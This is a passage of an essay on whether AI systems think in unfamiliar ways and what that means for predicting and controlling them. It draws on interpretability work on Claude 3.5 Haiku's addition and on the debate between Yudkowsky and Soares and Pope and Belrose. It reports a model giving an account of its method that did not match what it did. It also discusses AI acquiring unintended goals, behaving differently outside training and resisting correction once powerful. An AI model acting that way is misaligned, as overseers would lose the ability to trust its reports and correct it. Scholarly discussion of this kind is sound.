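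The high score is weak evidence of agreement because chance inflates CKA. In another of their comparisons, untrained networks with random numbers scored 0.864, while trained ones scored only 0.612. The low score is harder to dismiss, since chance would have raised it. But a model's last layers prepare the next piece of text, and these models don't all divide text into the same pieces, so some of the difference may be in how they put an answer into text rather than how they work it out.

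In mathematics, unlike in most other subjects, the models were more alike when most of them succeeded. On questions about science and common misconceptions, they were more alike when most of them failed. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, whereas there are many ways to reason well about science. They thought of this explanation after seeing the results, so it still needs a test. The explanation would fit how birds and mammals converged on similar sensory circuits, since different starting points can lead to the same design if few designs work.

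An unfamiliar structure therefore makes unfamiliar thinking more likely but doesn't guarantee it, and people with ordinary human brains can also think in unfamiliar ways. People with aphantasia, for example, can't picture things in their minds. Few people suspected this difference existed until Galton asked people to picture their breakfast tables.

### How a language model added 36 and 59

Even in arithmetic, a language model may not use the method that people learn at school. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They built a more readable approximation of the network out of learned features, such as one that responds to numbers ending in 6, and tracked which features influenced which.

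The model used two processes in parallel. One estimated the answer at roughly 92. The other looked only at the last digits, 6 and 9, and went straight to an answer ending in 5, as if it had memorised an addition table. Together they gave 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. They found no sign that it had used this method. Nothing in the training required the model's explanation of a sum to match the way it did the sum. The researchers suggest that it learned to explain sums from people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing them.

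*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) calls an intelligence outwardly familiar if it acts as people do, and inwardly familiar if it also uses the same underlying mechanisms. The model's addition and its explanation are outwardly familiar, but the process inside is unfamiliar.

That process isn't very alien, though. Someone checking a restaurant bill might estimate the total and then check the last digit. The model's method was hard to discover, because researchers needed new tools to find it and the model's own account was misleading, but it was easy to explain once they had found it. Saying that unfamiliar thinking is "harder to understand" may mean that it is hard to discover or that people couldn't grasp it even if they discovered it. The addition example supports only the first claim.

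### Predicting, explaining and knowing what it is like

"Understanding a mind" can mean predicting what it will do, explaining the mechanism behind its behaviour, or knowing what its experience is like. In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), the philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that the last is separate from the other two. Someone might learn everything about how a bat's brain handles echoes and still not know what perceiving by echo is like for the bat.

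| | Predicting behaviour | Explaining the mechanism | Knowing what its experience is like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bee | Fairly good for foraging and defending the nest, worse for new puzzles | Partial, with under a million neurons to study | Unknown, and it may have none |
| Person | Good, even in many new situations | Partial, with billions of neurons and little access to them | Possible to a large extent, by comparison with one's own |
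| Language model | Good for ordinary requests, worse for unusual ones | Partial, but researchers can inspect every part of an open model | Unknown, and it may have none |

Familiarity helps with some kinds of understanding much more than with others. People are very good at predicting one another and at imagining one another's experiences, because they can ask themselves what they would do or feel in the same position. But this doesn't tell them how neurons produce a decision. People understand how a small neural network produces its output better than they understand how a stranger's brain does, although the stranger is far more familiar.

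### Why strange minds are hard to predict

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue it is plausible, though not proven, that the stranger an intelligence is, the more easily people will misunderstand what it is doing. Their examples suggest this happens because people rely on knowing which abilities usually go together in humans. A person who does well on an intelligence test can probably also follow directions and plan a meal, so people can infer many other abilities from a high score. Language models can score above the human average on such tests, but people can infer far less from those scores about what else the models can do. Someone who judged a model by its score, as they would judge a person, could badly overestimate or underestimate its other abilities.

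Image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures, can make strange mistakes. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that people notice no difference, yet the program gives it a completely different label. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite a 2019 experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, who found that the programs were responding consistently to features of the pictures that people can't see. This is evidence against critics' conclusion that the programs learned nothing real about the objects. The mistakes look random to people because they can't see those features, but a researcher who knows how to detect the features can cause the mistakes at will. People can therefore predict even a strange system if they have found the rule it follows.

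Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI the strangest intelligence people have encountered. An octopus has to find food, avoid danger and mate, which gives people some idea of what it wants, whereas an AI system has no such biological needs. Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, similarly considers language models more exotic than a bee, an octopus or a cat, but very human-like in their use of language. People can ask a language model, but not an octopus, what it is trying to do, and can often guess its answer from what a person would write. A language model could therefore be stranger than an octopus overall but easier to predict in conversation.

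Human-like language can also make an unfamiliar mind harder to predict, because it hides how that mind differs from ours. An octopus is obviously unusual, so a careful observer won't assume that it thinks like a person. But when a language model says it added two numbers by carrying the one, the same observer may see no reason to check whether it did.

### Experience that nobody can imagine

Nagel thought there could be facts about experience that human concepts can't express. If so, an alien mind could be conscious in a way that people could never understand or even detect. Shanahan disagrees. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), he draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein to argue that words such as "conscious" get their meaning from people's lives together in a shared world. People can apply such words to something new only if they can "engineer an encounter" with it, in which they interact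 with it and recognise its purposes.

A person needs only diving equipment to get to know an octopus. Shanahan also imagines a white cube that astronauts find on the Moon. It does nothing visible, but scientists discover that its temperature changes are a computation that simulates a world with a creature in it. Engineers then find a way to put an object they control into that world. They still don't know whether the creature is conscious, but they can now get to know it, as divers get to know octopuses.

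Shanahan also describes a map with human-likeness on one axis and capacity for consciousness on the other. He thinks the region for minds that are highly conscious but very unlike humans is empty, and he has called it the "void of inscrutability" since 2016. If something behaved in complex ways that nobody could ever make sense of, he would say that the word "conscious" doesn't apply to it, not that it had hidden experiences. He also argues that people can't engineer an encounter with a simple chatbot, because it has no body in a world they share.

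A supporter of Nagel can object that Shanahan draws conclusions about what exists from what people can meaningfully say. If a disconnected hemisphere of a child's brain had dreams that nobody could detect, it seems the dreams would still be real. Shanahan accepts that an isolated mind such as a brain in a vat could be conscious, because someone could in principle reconnect it to a body. His view therefore excludes less than it first appears to. But it still implies that there can be no experience where an encounter is impossible even in principle, which many people will find at least as hard to believe as Nagel's hidden facts.

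This dispute matters for whether an unfamiliar being deserves moral concern, but much less for whether people can control it. Beekeepers can manage hives well without knowing what it is like to be a bee, and settling the dispute either way would not help anyone predict what a language model will write next.

### Looking inside a network

Mechanisms are easier to explain in artificial neural networks than in animals. Recording from an octopus is difficult because it pulls out the electrodes. A researcher with access to a network can read every number in it, run it again on exactly the same input, and change one part to see what happens.

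Some of the results look familiar. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, features for possible rhyming words, such as "rabbit", became active before it began the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with a different rhyme. So it seems to plan its rhymes, as a human poet might. They also asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found that some of the same features were active in all three languages.

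But researchers can have access to every number in a model without knowing what the numbers do. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even those explanations describe a simplified copy of part of the model, so they may leave out something important.

Researchers can also find information in a network that the network barely uses. Usama and Chang trained a simple test to predict from one model's internal activity whether its answer would be correct. On other models, the test was right 66 per cent of the time. When they removed the activity the test relied on, only 1.5 to 5.5 per cent of the models' answers changed. They conclude that the models contain this information without acting on it. The evidence is thin, though, because always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9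 per cent of the time. The test may have detected too little information for its removal to matter much.

In six of the smaller models, the researchers also switched off single attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Switching off the most important head changed at least 20 per cent of the answers in each model, and 63 per cent in one. The researchers had found parts that the models depended on without learning what those parts did.

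Explaining one network may also help researchers explain others. If capable networks represent the same things as similar, a researcher who has worked out how one network represents animals can work out the next more easily. But if Usama and Chang are right that models reason differently from one another once they have taken in a question, this will help least with the reasoning, which matters most for predicting behaviour.

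### Control without understanding

To control something is to reliably get the behaviour one wants from it, which can take very little understanding. Beekeepers used smoke to calm their bees for thousands of years before chemists identified, in the 1960s, an alarm scent that the smoke is thought to mask. Aristotle, who wrote about bees in detail, believed that each hive had a king. Farmers produced gentler cattle and more obedient dogs long before anyone knew about genes, by breeding from the animals that behaved as they wanted.

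People can also understand others without controlling them. A doctor may understand a patient's addiction without being able to end it. Guards may control a prisoner who understands them better than they understand him. So understanding often helps with control but is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

"Reliably" matters in the definition because behaviour can be reliable in some circumstances and not in others. Smoke works on bees because they react to it in much the same way every summer, and because earlier beekeepers were stung while working out what to do. Breeders likewise controlled the traits they selected for, such as flat faces in dogs, but not always the others, and some flat-faced breeds have trouble breathing.

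People can also lose control of animals with familiar minds. In 1957, African honeybees escaped from a research apiary in Brazil and bred with the local European bees. Their descendants defended their nests much more fiercely and eventually spread as far as the southern United States. Scientists had no special difficulty understanding these bees, which thought much like other honeybees, but the bees were aggressive and nobody could recapture them.

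### Will an AI want what its makers want?

Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Nate Soares think that control over advanced AI will fail because of the AI's goals. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers grow AI systems instead of building them piece by piece. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system's behaviour scores well. It doesn't let developers specify the system's goals directly or see which goals it has acquired.

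Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI to evolution. Sugar was a useful source of energy for early humans, so those who liked sweet food had more surviving children. Their descendants kept the taste for sweetness, but invented sweeteners that satisfy it without providing energy. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to go wrong in a similar way. An AI may acquire tastes that lead it to act as its developers wish during training, but to do bizarre things once it has many more options. If it were also much more capable than people, it could harm them in pursuing those tastes, and they might get no second chance to correct the mistake.

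The comparison with evolution is persuasive partly because it is about humans, but that is also why it doesn't support the claim that the danger comes from an unfamiliar structure. Human minds are the most familiar there are, and people still ended up wanting things other than what evolution selected for. The argument depends on the difference between selecting for behaviour and choosing a goal, and that difference could exist in a mind that thought exactly as people do.

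Pope and Belrose (2023) argue the opposite in *AI is easy to control*. Animal trainers can't directly change the connections in an animal's brain. They can only offer rewards and hope the animal learns the right lesson. Developers can work out how each number in a network should change to make the behaviour they want more likely, and change them all. They can also put a copy of the network into any number of situations and reset it afterwards, which nobody can do with a dog or a person.

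Pope and Belrose claim that full access makes a network easier to shape, even if developers don't understand what all the numbers mean. Breeders shaped dogs without any knowledge of genes, and on this view developers can shape a network much faster and more precisely. The argument about unfamiliar minds may therefore fail in the same way as the reasoning about penguins, because being software makes a network's structure unfamiliar but also makes it very easy to change.

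However, a developer with access to every number may still not know which change is needed. Suppose a program learns to fetch a red ball from a room where the ball always lies by the window. It might have learned to fetch red balls, or to fetch whatever lies by the window. Its behaviour in training is perfect either way, and the difference appears only when someone moves the ball. Training therefore provides no basis for choosing between the two, even if it can adjust every number.

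Pope and Belrose could reply that the developer should move the ball during training, which is easy with software. They also point out that the human brain's reward system gives most people similar basic motives, such as empathy, even though no child encounters every situation. So behaviour in a limited range of situations may be a better guide to motives than the ball example suggests. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that the most important situation is one in which the AI is powerful enough to resist correction, which developers can't safely create in advance.

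Pope and Belrose make a good case that developers can shape an AI's behaviour in situations they can reproduce, but Yudkowsky and Soares give good reason to doubt that this will carry over to very different situations. No AI has yet clearly surpassed people in everything, so they disagree largely about how far experience with today's AI applies to one that has.

### Strange thinking, unwanted goals and superior ability

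People who call an AI "alien" may mean that it thinks strangely, that it wants something strange, or that it is much more capable than they are. An AI can have any one of these traits without the others, and each causes different problems for control.

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers in a strange way, but this is harmless because it gets the right answer. A pocket calculator works even less like a person, and it is easy to control. An accountant who steals from a client thinks in a familiar way, but the client still loses control of the money because of what the accountant wants and is able to do.

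People can fail to control a more capable mind even when they know its goal. A beginner playing chess against a strong program knows that its goal is to win. The beginner can't predict its moves, since anyone who always could would be able to play as well as it does, but can confidently predict that it will win. If the program were on the beginner's side, its moves would be just as hard to predict, but this would be no cause for concern. So the program's goal matters more than whether people can follow its reasoning.

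The danger that Yudkowsky and Soares describe requires both unwanted goals and superior ability. An unfamiliar way of thinking can make this danger harder to notice, though the danger doesn't depend on it. People are used to detecting bad intentions in one another from signs such as an evasive answer or an inconsistent story. A mind that works differently may not show these signs, or may show them when nothing is wrong. If a model can misdescribe how it adds two numbers without intending to deceive, it could misdescribe what it wants in the same way.

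### When behaviour must be foreseen

The argument from unfamiliar structure is weakest when the same kind of situation recurs. A company that uses a language model to sort invoices can check the results, find out which mistakes the model makes and decide whether they are tolerable. A long record of good results is enough to justify relying on the model, even if it doesn't read invoices as people do. Beekeepers were justified in relying on bees for the same reason.

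The argument is strongest when people have to know in advance what a mind will do in a situation it has never faced. Most people have never been in a burning building, but their friends can be fairly sure that they would try to get out and would warn anyone they passed. Their friends can predict this from what people have in common, without a record of earlier fires. Someone who relies on an unfamiliar mind can't make predictions by assuming that it resembles them. They also can't safely assume that it will extend its past behaviour as a person would. For example, a mind that seemed to be fetching a particular object might have been fetching whatever lay by the window.

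A good explanation of how a mind works can make up for its unfamiliarity. Engineers trust a calculator with sums nobody has ever entered because they know how it works and can show that its method applies to any two numbers it can hold. Researchers have begun to explain how one language model adds small numbers, but they have no comparable explanation of how a model would act if it ran a power station during an emergency no one had planned for.

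How much this matters depends on how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could correct it. A beekeeper whose hive does badly in a wet spring can try something else next year. An operator who hands control of a power station to an AI system may find out what it has learned only during an emergency, when it might be too late to correct a mistake.
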